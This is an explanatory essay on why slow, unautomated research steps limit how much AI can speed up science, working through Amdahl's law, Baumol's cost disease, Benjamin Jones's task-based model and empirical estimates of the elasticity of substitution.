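# Unautomated Bottleneck Steps in Research and Idea Production

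## Research as a chain of tasks

A research project is a chain of tasks, and it yields a result only when every task is finished. A researcher picks a question, finds a method, collects data or runs an experiment, waits for the outcome, checks it and writes it up. AI systems now do a large part of this work in some fields and little of it in others. When machines take over most of the tasks, the few that stay slow or costly are the bottleneck steps that limit the output of the whole chain. How tightly they limit research matters most for a scenario in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

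### Two projects, step by step

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) lists the tasks in two ordinary projects: designing a cancer drug and writing an economics paper based on confidential US government data. Most of the tasks fall fairly clearly into thinking, handling physical things, or waiting, though Jones does not sort them by kind.

The drug project begins with a mutation that drives the cancer. Identifying it is largely data analysis, which is cognitive labor. The team then works out the shape and function of the protein involved. This once took long physical work at the bench, but AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has turned much of it into computation. The shape alone does not determine how the protein behaves, because cells alter proteins after making them, for instance by attaching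 phosphate groups. Measuring those changes is physical work that requires electron microscopes, magnetic resonance machines and mass spectrometers. Next, the team searches for a compound that disrupts the cancer's machinery strongly enough and with few side effects. Designing candidates is cognitive work, but the team then has to make them physically. Last, the team tests the compound in cells, in animals and in people. Dosing and measuring are also physical work, but much of the time is spent waiting to see whether tumors shrink and whether anyone falls ill. According to Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, an AI system might design promising candidates in hours, but testing them in mice and then in humans would still take years.

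The economics project, by contrast, consists mostly of cognitive tasks and waiting. The researcher thinks of a question and a strategy for answering it with data, writes a proposal to the US Census Bureau, and waits for approval. The data sit in secure Research Data Centers, so the researcher has to gain access to one nearby, which is a small physical step. The researcher then learns how the databases are laid out, writes code for the statistical analysis, and goes back and forth between results and robustness checks. Before anything leaves the center, it must go through a disclosure process, which for the researcher is mostly waiting.

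Nearly all of the effort in the second project is thinking, but thinking may not take up most of the elapsed time. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes the same pattern in biology, where data agreements between universities and approvals for protected genomic data take many months, and peer review adds more.

Both projects involve going back to earlier steps. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) described how an economist opens a dataset, finds that it lacks the right measurement, and has to get other data. If the new data need a new approval, the economist has to wait again. An AI system that thinks of better questions at the outset could avoid some of these repeats, so faster thinking can slightly reduce the time spent on slow steps.

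Fields differ in the share of research tasks that are cognitive. Benjamin Jones puts pure mathematics and software design at one end, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and drug development and particle physics at the other, where experiments make up a large share. Within a field, AI tools are also stronger for some tasks than others. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast strong design aids such as AlphaFold with the subtler help AI gives in generating questions.

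### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 36 months, of which 12 go on reading, coding and writing and 24 on approvals and experiments. AI now makes the first part instant. The project takes 24 months, so it runs 1.5 times as fast, and no further improvement in AI's reading, coding or writing can make it any faster. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the speed of a system depends on the speed of its parts. If a fraction p of the time becomes s times as fast, then

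speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If p is one third and s is unlimited, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.5. If s is only 10, the 12 months shrink to 1.2 and the speed-up is already 1.43, so raising s from 10 to infinity would save only about five more weeks. To make the whole project ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90% of the original time, including much of the time spent on approvals and experiments.

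Duraisamy applies the rule to commercial aviation, where AI can help design better wings but companies must still build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators and replace fleets. If AI can address 30% of the bottleneck, perfect AI gives a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on p, and the 30% used here is a guess. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic and allows that some effects may compound.

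The law has two limits. It applies to latency, the time one project takes from start to finish, but does not cap throughput, the number of projects that finish in a year, because a richer laboratory can run a hundred slow projects side by side. It also applies only when the amount of each step is fixed. In practice, a laboratory can often do less of a slow step by doing more of a fast one, such as screening compounds on a computer so that fewer need testing at the bench. Benjamin Jones's formulas allow for this and give somewhat larger gains.

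### Baumol's cost disease

The same logic applies to money. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share. This is known as Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones illustrates it with the combine harvester, which made corn very cheap, and the restaurant meal, which a cook and waiters provide much as they did fifty years ago. People now spend little on what machines made cheap and a larger share of their money on what nobody has learned to improve. The same would happen in a laboratory that spent half its budget on data analysis and half on animal tests if analysis became a hundred times cheaper. Work that used to cost 100 would then cost 50.5, so the same budget would buy about twice as much research, with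 99% of the money going to animal tests. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They give computing as a cautionary example, because speed rose by a factor of about 10^11 between a British code-breaking machine of 1943 and the fastest supercomputer of 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

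The example also shows why the automation share (the fraction of research tasks that machines do) is a poor guide to the cost share (the fraction of the budget spent on those tasks). For instance, machines might do 90% of the tasks while accounting for only 1% of the budget.

### Complements and σ

How much a slow step holds back research depends on whether more of something else can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a laboratory that minimizes its costs uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 the relative amounts stay the same, because the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like engines and airframes. At σ = 1 the increase in use offsets the fall in price, so each input keeps its share of the budget. Below 1 the cheaper input's share of the budget falls, which is Baumol's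 pattern.

Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, so unlimited amounts of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Benjamin Jones told the audience in San Francisco that "bottlenecks kill infinities". Suppose two equally important research tasks each start with an output of 1, and the output of only one grows without limit. If σ is 1, total output also grows without limit. If σ is 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that the smaller number dominates, and it approaches 2. If σ is 0, total output stays at 1.

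Complementarity can be even stricter when errors matter. A rocket cannot fly without its engine. In Jones's view, a system that is right 98% of the time can do very well on a mathematics test but ruin a research project with its errors in the other 2%. Economists often speak of "weak links" for this reason.

### The idea production function

Amdahl's law describes one project. For the progress of a whole field, economists use an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new ideas from research inputs and the stock of existing ideas. The standard version goes back to the economist Charles Jones (no relation of the argument to Benjamin's, though the two have written together) in 1995:

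dA/dt = δ · A^φ · R^λ

A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so researchers measure A through its effects. For the whole economy, they use productivity. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast the stock grows. R is research effort, measured in people, money or machine work, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

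The exponent λ determines how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, while at λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. The usual reason for a λ below 1 is duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second shoe factory that copies the first doubles output, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing.

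The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is above 0, earlier ideas make new ones easier to find, as when a new instrument helps later researchers. When φ is below 0, they make new ones harder to find because the easiest ideas have already been taken, like fish from a pond. Aghion and colleagues add that AI might overcome some human limits, such as the shrinking share of all knowledge that any one person can master, but "would not change what is in the pond".

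Diminishing returns to research are the tendency of new ideas to need more effort as earlier ones are found, and in the formula they correspond to φ below 1. It is easy to misread this, since φ can be positive and returns still diminish. Let φ be 0.5 and λ be 1, and let the stock of ideas quadruple. The same researchers now add ideas twice as fast, but to a stock four times as large, so the growth rate has halved, and it takes twice as many researchers to restore it. This seems to be the normal condition. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues report, φ is well below 1, and steady progress has required ever more research. (Some works, among them the survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), write the formula for the growth rate and use β for 1 − φ.)

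The formula treats R as a single quantity. Aghion and colleagues build it from many research tasks, some done by machines and some by people. If those tasks are complements, adding machines raises R for a while, and after that R depends on the number of people who do the remaining tasks. Automating one more task raises R because the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks, but their number then limits R again, at a higher level.

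### Exponential and explosive growth

Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant. An economy that grows by 2% a year, for example, doubles about every 35 years. Growth is explosive when the rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 35 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, the times add up to 70 years, so the economy would double infinitely many times within 70 years. Not every explosive path reaches infinite output. Aghion and colleagues distinguish growth whose rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date from growth that reaches infinite output at a finite date. Infinite output is a product of the equations. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that real constraints rule it out, since some problems must be solved in sequence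 and hardware can run only so fast. The term is also commonly used more loosely. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses it to mean growth about ten times as fast as today's.

With a fixed number of human researchers and φ below 1, the growth of ideas slows down. Automated research could change that, because R would no longer be fixed. Better AI would mean more and better research effort, which would in turn produce better AI. If this feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth explodes. A software-driven explosion would be the fastest kind, because it would require only better algorithms running on existing chips.

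AI systems have begun to contribute to their own development. At Anthropic, according to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote only a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In March 2026 they did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August they did 26%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

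Several economists think that a step that stays slow would stop the explosion, or at least delay it for a long time. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone, because computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, conclude from the history of American automation that weak links moderate the explosion. Benjamin Jones expects research to accelerate somewhat but doubts the more radical forecasts, because experiments will limit its pace.

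Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models one way it might. Research tasks are complements in the model, but the share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. Chan and colleagues also hold that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but they concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

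## How much automating some research steps speeds up the whole

A laboratory can estimate how much faster it would work if machines became very good at some of its tasks. To do so, it needs to know what it spends on each task and how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Benjamin Jones, whose paper supplied the drug and census projects above, worked out the formulas. With the values he uses most, machines that were infinitely good at tasks making up a third of the budget would slightly more than double the pace of research.

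### A laboratory with a fixed budget

The laboratory in Jones's model wants the fastest possible progress on one outcome, such as the efficiency of a solar cell or survival with a particular cancer, and it has a fixed budget. The work is a continuum of tasks numbered from 0 to 1, so a third of the tasks is simply a stretch of length one third. People can do all of them. Machines can do some, and "machines" here covers microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. Total research effort R combines the output r(j) of every task j:

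R = [ ∫ r(j)^((σ−1)/σ) dj ]^(σ/(σ−1))

This R enters the idea production function with λ equal to 1, so doubling R doubles the pace of progress. Jones writes θ for the exponent (σ − 1)/σ and mostly uses θ = −1 (σ = 1/2), which makes R the harmonic mean of the task outputs.

How much AI speeds up the laboratory depends on the share of tasks that machines do, on their output per dollar at those tasks, and on σ. The first two are connected because a machine is used for a task only if it produces at least as much per dollar as a person would. When machines only match people's output per dollar, their share of the cost equals their share of the tasks. As machines improve, their cost share falls below their task share. For example, if machines do half of the tasks but account for a third of the budget, then at σ = 1/2 they produce four times as much per dollar as people do.

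### The ceiling

Let c(j) be the cost of one unit of output at task j. The laboratory gets the most from its money when the last dollar spent on each task adds the same amount to R. With the formula above, this means spending on each task in proportion to c(j)^(1−σ). At σ = 1/2, for example, a task whose unit cost falls to a quarter gets half as much money as before and produces twice as much, relative to the other tasks.

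Putting these amounts back into the formula gives the cost of one unit of R:

P = [ ∫ c(j)^(1−σ) dj ]^(1/(1−σ))

A budget D buys D/P units of research effort. Each task's part of the integral, as a fraction of the total, is also its share of the budget. This makes the next step easy. Let machine tasks have a cost share s, and let machines become m times as productive at the same price. Their part of the integral shrinks by a factor of m^(1−σ) and the rest stays as it was, so

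speed-up = [ (1 − s) + s · m^(−(1−σ)) ]^(−1/(1−σ)).

As m grows without limit, the second term vanishes and leaves the ceiling:

maximum speed-up = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Jones sets s at one third, since labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and international statistics. At σ = 1/2 the ceiling is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. This generously assumes that everything the laboratory buys other than labor, including its buildings and chemicals, becomes infinitely productive while people keep doing the same tasks they do now.

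Better AI would improve only some of those purchases. If AI covers only half of that third, s is one sixth and the ceiling falls to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44. The weak-link effect applies twice here, first among the machine tasks and then across the whole laboratory. Infinite productivity at half of the machine tasks makes machines as a group only four times as productive, because the other half still depends on telescopes, reagents and electricity. A fourfold improvement across a third of the budget then speeds up the laboratory by 44%.

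Most of the gain also comes early. With s at one third and σ at 1/2, machines that are ten times as productive speed up research 1.68 times. A hundredfold improvement speeds it up 2.04 times and a thousandfold improvement 2.18 times, which is nearly the ceiling. At the start, a 1% improvement in machines speeds up research by s%, or a third of a percent, but this effect shrinks because s falls as machines get better. After a hundredfold improvement, machines take less than 5% of the budget, so improving them further saves almost nothing. If s stayed at one third, a thousandfold improvement would speed up research tenfold instead of 2.18 times.

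### Why Amdahl's law gives a smaller number

Steps that AI made instant also accounted for a third of the 36-month project in the previous section, but Amdahl's law gave a speed-up of 1.5 instead of 2.25. The speed-ups differ because of what happens to the resources that AI frees.

Suppose first that the laboratory cannot move its money, so that each task keeps the budget it had. Because the laboratory had divided its budget well beforehand, the machine tasks make up a share s of the integral for R, just as they make up a share s of spending. The exponent in that integral is negative when σ is below 1, so tasks with infinite output contribute nothing to it, and 1 − s of it remains. The speed-up is therefore

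(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 1/2 the exponent is −1 and the result is 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's law for a step that takes no time. If the laboratory then reallocates its budget, the remaining tasks go from a fraction 1 − s of the money to all of it, so the laboratory can do 1/(1 − s) times as much of each. Multiplying the two effects gives the full ceiling, with its exponent of −1/(1−σ). In the example, the better machines contribute a factor of 1.5 and the extra money another 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

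A laboratory that automates an analyst's work can spend the salary on a technician, but it cannot use the time saved to shorten an animal trial. If AI finishes the reading and coding a year early, the tumors still take just as long to respond.

The ceilings for several values of σ show how much depends on whether money can move, and how much more depends on σ.

| σ | A third of the budget, money moves | A third of the budget, money stays | Half of the budget, money moves | Half of the budget, money stays |
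|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3.4 | 2.25 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 38 | 1,024 | 512 |

Amdahl's 1.5 also appears in the table at σ = 0 with movable money. In that case each project needs a fixed amount of every task, so the money the laboratory saves on analysis pays for more projects of the same kind. At σ = 1/2 the laboratory can also use more computer screening and fewer bench tests for each result, which accounts for the gain beyond 1.5.

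The table also shows the difference between two figures that are easy to confuse. In his online talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones said that infinite productivity at half of the tasks would only double the output of cancer research. That figure assumes that spending on each task stays the same. The formula in his paper, which allows money to move between tasks, gives a factor of 4 if those tasks take half of the budget.

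For most laboratories, the actual speedup probably lies between the two versions, and closer to the lower one in the first years. A grant may forbid moving money from computing to staff, and a statistician cannot quickly retrain as a surgeon. Over time a laboratory can hire different staff, but the upper version still applies only to steps that more money can expand, which excludes a trial that has to run for five years.

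### More tasks or better machines

So far people have kept all of their tasks. Now let AI take over some of them, and let ρ be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. If machines are also infinitely productive, as a superintelligence might be, the ceiling becomes

[ ρ · (1 − s) ]^(−1/(1−σ)).

With s at 1/3 and σ at 1/2, a superintelligence that does 25% of today's human tasks speeds up research by a factor of at most 4. If it does 90% of them, the maximum is a factor of 225. These limits are high partly because the calculation assumes infinite machine productivity. The table below repeats the calculation for ordinary improvements, with machines doing half of all tasks at the start, as in Jones's example.

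| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

In the top row, where AI improves only at tasks machines already do, even infinite productivity yields little speed-up. In the column for a tenfold improvement, the speed-up rises from 1.7 to 22.5 as machines take over more tasks. Making machines better at a task lowers the cost of that task, which soon becomes negligible. Automating a new task removes it from the human tasks that set the ceiling, and lets people put their time and the laboratory's money into the remaining tasks. At σ = 1/2, halving the range of human tasks quadruples the ceiling.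 Jones therefore concludes that the breadth of AI's abilities matters more than brilliance at a few tasks.

The first column shows the limit of that conclusion. If machines took over every task but were no more productive than today, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If machines cost as much as people for the same output, full automation would bring no gain at all. Automating more tasks therefore speeds up research a great deal only when machines can do those tasks much more cheaply than people.

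*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about AI companies, but with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips instead of a fixed budget. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and computing power is unlimited, research effort reaches at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the researchers would achieve alone. The formula has the same exponent because researchers, like money, can move to the remaining tasks. At σ = 1/2 and α = 0.9, this ceiling is 100. But if the chips can run only enough AI to do the work of ten times the human staff, research effort is only about 11 times what the staff would achieve alone, because the AI labor has to cover nine tenths of the tasks. Extending AI to more tasks would hardly help, because it would spread the same chips more thinly and total effort could never exceed the sum of human and machine labor.

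Jones supports the case for breadth with tools that already far outperform people. A computer runs a regression on a million observations in seconds, while the same calculation by hand would take a lifetime. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye by a similarly large margin. As far as anyone can tell, economics, astronomy and medicine still did not start to advance ten times as fast, though Jones concedes that progress in economics is hard to measure. These examples fit the formula, but they are weaker evidence about σ than they seem, because a small cost share is enough to explain the lack of a tenfold speedup. If a tool covers only a tenth of a field's spending, infinite productivity gives at most 1.2 times the old pace at σ = 1/2 and 2.9 times even at σ = 0.9.

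Biomedicine shows how much the last few unimproved steps matter. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided a project into nine tasks:

- reviewing what is known
- forming hypotheses
- designing experiments
- obtaining ethics approval
- carrying out the experiments
- analyzing data
- interpreting results
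- writing the manuscript
- publishing it

The only physical task is carrying out the experiments. From published examples, the researchers estimated that future AI might speed up cognitive tasks as much as 100 times and physical ones as much as 25 times. If every task went at least 25 times as fast, the whole project would too, however easily tasks can substitute for one another (σ). But the researchers warn that some biological processes can't be sped up, and that limits on data access and the need for human oversight could also slow research. If delays that can't be shortened took up a tenth of a project's elapsed time, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at 10 times.

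### What a tenfold speed-up would take

People often define transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution raised economic growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. Jones therefore calls AI transformative for a given outcome if it makes progress on that outcome ten times as fast. The tenfold threshold is a convention that the editors of the volume containing his paper suggested.

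With s at one third and σ at 1/2, the ceiling equals 10 when ρ is about 0.47. AI therefore has to take over about half of today's human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, and at that share it would have to be infinitely productive at them. The required productivity falls quickly as the share rises. If machines take over 60% of the human tasks, they have to become roughly 100 times as productive as now. At 80%, a tenfold improvement is nearly enough, and if they take over all the tasks, about 4.4 times is enough.

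Jones applies this to a scenario from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Jones asks how many research tasks those geniuses could do without leaving the datacenter. If they could do at most half of what human researchers do now, then at σ = 1/2 they would not speed up research tenfold, however many there were and however fast they worked.

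The 50% threshold is sensitive to σ, which researchers have to estimate and which probably differs between fields. A tenfold speed-up would become possible after automating about 30% of human tasks at σ = 2/3, or about 73% at σ = 1/4. The threshold also depends on the assumption that doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in pace requires a hundredfold increase in R, and the threshold rises from about half of human tasks to 85%.

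Counting automated tasks also isn't enough to tell whether AI has passed the threshold. In the model, all human tasks cost the same, so half of the tasks account for half of the spending on labor. In a real laboratory, however, one task may take a morning and another two years. Jones proposes measuring the automation share with AI benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately gradable pieces. In 2025, the best AI system replicated 21% of the work. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, but researchers would still need to weight a higher score by what each piece costs when people do it. They would also need to compare prices, because a task counts as automated only if the machine does it for less than a person would.

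### Where the model stops

Jones assumes that wages and equipment prices stay fixed. This is reasonable for one laboratory, and perhaps for all of research, which makes up only about 3% of the economy. It is less reasonable if AI frees money in every laboratory at once. They would all try to hire the same technicians and book the same microscopes, so prices would rise and the freed money would buy less than the formula assumes. The result would then move towards the lower figures for the case in which the money is not moved. Jones argues that strong bottlenecks would keep AI's effect on the wider economy small, so prices would not change much. That seems right for the economy as a whole, but less so for the skills and instruments that every laboratory would want.

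The formula also uses the same σ for every pair of tasks and for improvements of any size. A laboratory may easily replace its first hundred bench tests with simulations but be unable to replace the last ten. In that case σ falls as machines improve, and a value estimated from small changes would overstate the ceiling.

These initial speed-ups compare the pace of progress just before and just after AI improves, with the stock of ideas unchanged. If φ is below 1, as it seems to be for the whole economy and for computer chips, the growth rate then starts to fall. With a speed-up of 2.25, a constant budget and a φ of 0.5, growth returns to its old rate once the stock of ideas is about five times as large. Jones notes, however, that even a modest acceleration would matter enormously if it lasted. Raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about the same as the 1.44-fold speed-up in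 the earlier example, would raise living standards about 50-fold over 150 years. But his own remarks on φ give reason to doubt that one burst of better AI could keep growth at 2.6% for that long. AI would probably have to keep improving or taking over new tasks. The figures also apply to one outcome at a time, and slow fields would in turn hold back the economy, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck".

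Finally, machines in the model can take over tasks from people, but no task disappears and no new one arises. In reality, new tools create work. If AI proposes a thousand plausible drug targets, somebody has to decide which ones deserve a trial. Jones cites a comment by the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed important parts of the research but people still do a large share of the tasks.

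AI might also remove tasks altogether, and then the ceiling would be too low. A simulation that biologists trusted as much as an animal experiment, for example, would make the mice unnecessary. Hebenstreit and colleagues left such replacements out because they are hard to predict, and estimated only how far AI could accelerate the methods biologists use now. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who edited the volume containing Jones's paper, raise a similar possibility in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. They cite work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan on algorithms that turn researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses, and suggest that this could accelerate discovery in ways that an analysis of bottlenecks might miss.

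## How strongly research steps depend on one another

The threshold for a tenfold speed-up is about half of today's human research tasks at σ = 1/2, but only about 16% at σ = 3/4. Economists have published estimates of σ near both values, so forecasts depend heavily on which estimates are reliable and whether they apply to AI at all.

### Evidence from research teams

The value of 1/2 comes from a study of people, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones analyzed 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They gave every researcher an index of individual citation impact. They assumed that the impact of a joint paper depends on an average of its authors' indices, multiplied by a factor for team size, but they did not assume which kind of average. Because researchers work with different people on different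 papers, and sometimes alone, they could estimate the indices and the kind of average together.

Suppose authors with indices of 10 and 40 write a paper. The ordinary average is 25, the geometric mean (σ = 1) is 20 and the harmonic mean (σ = 1/2) is 16. Under the harmonic mean, doubling the stronger author's index raises the team's average only from 16 to 17.8, while doubling the weaker author's index raises it to 26.7. Ahmadpoor and Jones ran the estimate separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median field was near the harmonic mean. Jones later wrote that σ below 1 "appears universally". The 2019 tables do not support quite so strong a claim, but they are strong evidence that σ is below 1 in the typical field.

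The study varied people rather than machines. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and says the same analytic principles apply. The method can be used for machines too, but there are several reasons to doubt that the study's numerical result holds for them.

Coauthors are better substitutes for each other than the tasks they do, because a strong author can take over some of a weak author's work. σ between tasks could therefore be lower than 1/2. But coauthors don't team up at random. A senior scientist may keep the best ideas for papers with equally senior colleagues and give a modest one to a student. The student's paper then gets few citations even if the student did everything well, so the student wrongly appears as a bottleneck in the estimate.

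The study also measured differences in quality, whereas AI would often change the quantity and price of a step. One careless statistician can spoil a paper by three excellent biologists, and more biology will not repair it. But a laboratory can run a thousand cheap simulations to choose which ten experiments to do, and citation data on coauthors contain nothing comparable.

Human specialization may also lower the estimate of σ. In his San Francisco talk, Jones described work with Ryan Hill and others on the "pivot penalty", the finding that papers and patents have less impact the further researchers move from their earlier work. The penalty grew between the 1970s and the 2010s. So a biochemist cannot easily stand in for a statistician. An AI system trained on the literature of every field perhaps could, and then σ would be higher in a laboratory that uses AI than in a human team. The penalty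 would also slow the people whom AI frees from their old tasks, because they would be worse at the new ones.

So the team study is good evidence that weak contributions hold back strong ones, but much weaker evidence that σ is 1/2 for machines. Jones suggests a more direct test, in which researchers could take an AI benchmark made up of many research tasks, vary the inputs to some of them, and measure how much the overall result changes.

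### Researchers and research capital

A second kind of estimate treats all of a country's research as one process with two inputs. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated σ between research capital and research labor in the United States from 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the output. They measured labor as hours worked by scientists, engineers, technicians and related professions. For capital, they added up past research investment and assumed that 15% of the stock wears out each year. They fitted the idea production function together with a second equation, which relates spending on the two inputs to the amounts of each.

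The economists' preferred estimates of σ are 0.76 and 0.79, both clearly below 1, which would make research capital and research labor complements, though less strict ones than the members of a team. This result depends on what the economists assume about how the productivity of each input changes over time.

| Assumption about productivity | σ | Significantly different from 1 at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
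| The same steady growth for labor and capital | 0.84 | No |
| Growth for labor that can speed up or slow down, none for capital | 2.53 | No |
| Separate steady growth for labor and capital | 0.74 | No, but nearly |
| Growth that can speed up or slow down for both | 0.99 | No |
| Steady growth for labor, waves for capital | 0.79 | Yes |
| The same, with the weight of capital estimated too | 0.76 | Yes |

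The versions with waves fit the data far better than the rest, and their estimates of σ stayed below 1 when the economists tried other measures of capital and labor. But the economists infer the waves from the same data they use to estimate σ, rather than observing them directly, and without the waves they cannot rule out σ = 1. The historical variation is also small. Research capital per unit of labor less than doubled between 1968 and 2014, so the data are a weak basis for predicting what happens if AI multiplies research labor a thousandfold.

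The two preferred estimates show how risky such a prediction is. If AI supplied unlimited research labor while the stock of capital stayed the same, output could rise to at most 67 times its present level under the estimate with σ at 0.79. The maximum is 16 times under the estimate with σ at 0.76, which also gives capital more weight. With σ at 1/2 and capital's weight at one third, it would be 3 times.

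The study's measure of capital is also a problem, because the US national accounts treat research spending itself as investment, and researchers' wages are a large part of that spending. The measured stock is therefore closer to accumulated past research than to a count of microscopes and computers. Growiec and colleagues attribute their result to a shortage of laboratory equipment and recommend building more. They may be right, but their data cannot distinguish a shortage of equipment from a shortage of earlier results to build on. Estimates of σ between research compute and researchers in AI companies vary even more widely.

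### Better instruments and the pace of discovery

For fields without estimates, Jones offers two rough tests. One is to ask whether a mistake in a single critical step ruins the whole project, as a missing engine grounds a rocket. If it does, σ is at most 1. But at σ = 1, unlimited improvement in one step still brings unlimited progress, even though a project with a missing step fails. The test can therefore show that a step is necessary, but not that it limits the pace of progress.

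The other test is historical and can exclude σ = 1. Jones asks whether progress exploded when an important research task became vastly easier. Even with telescopes and microscopes, astronomers struggle to explain dark matter and biologists struggle with many diseases. Jones estimates that computation per dollar rose by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while economy-wide productivity rose by a factor of about three.

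Suppose calculation once took a fifth of a field's research budget and then became ten billion times cheaper. The field would advance 100 times as fast at σ = 1, about 3 times as fast at σ = 0.8, and about 1.6 times as fast at σ = 1/2. A hundredfold acceleration in economics or astronomy would be hard to miss, so the history of instruments is strong evidence against a σ of 1 or more for tasks such as calculation. It provides little evidence for choosing between 0.8 and 1/2, because a threefold acceleration spread over several decades could easily escape notice.

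Diminishing returns could also have hidden the effect of better tools. If ideas were getting harder to find, better tools may have helped research a good deal but only kept its pace from falling. Growiec and colleagues find a possible sign of such an effect. In their analysis, growth in patent applications accelerated sharply between the early 1980s and the 2000s, when laboratories were adopting computers and networks, and then slowed. American courts also became friendlier to patent holders in the 1980s, so some of the rise may reflect more patenting rather than more ideas. Either way, the acceleration was much smaller than the improvement in computing.

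The usual reply to the historical argument is that all of these tools were narrow. A telescope cannot interpret what it shows, and regression software cannot come up with a better question. A general AI system that finishes the data analysis can go on to interpret the results and design the next experiment. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) give this view some support. They see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, which spreads widely and keeps improving, and an invention in the method of invention, which makes research more efficient through better observation, analysis, communication or organization. A microscope is also an invention in the method of invention, but it improves only observation, whereas generative AI could help with most of these activities.

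This reply leaves σ unchanged. Unimproved steps still hold back the rest, but the prediction is that fewer steps will stay unimproved, which in Jones's formulas means a larger automation share. The record of narrow tools cannot refute that prediction, but it gives one reason for caution, because new instruments have often created new work for people, as computers did in particle physics. A general system could also do much of that new work if the work is cognitive.

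### Redesigning research around a missing step

The value of σ, treated as fixed so far, depends on how much time researchers have to change their methods. A method that a laboratory already uses needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions. Over several years, researchers can invent or adopt a different method with different proportions, which makes σ higher for the laboratory as a whole than for either method alone.

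Suppose one method needs a day of calculation and one physical test per result, and a day of calculation and a test cost $1,000 each. A second method needs 100 days of calculation but only a tenth of a test. The first method costs $2,000 per result and the second $100,100, so nobody uses the second. If calculation becomes free, the cost per result falls to $1,000 with the first method and $100 with the second. A laboratory then gets twice as many results for its money as before if it keeps the first method, and 20 times as many if it switches. Switching raises the ceiling on results per dollar tenfold, even though neither method allows any substitution between calculation and testing (σ = 0 for both). A ceiling remains because the second method still needs some testing.

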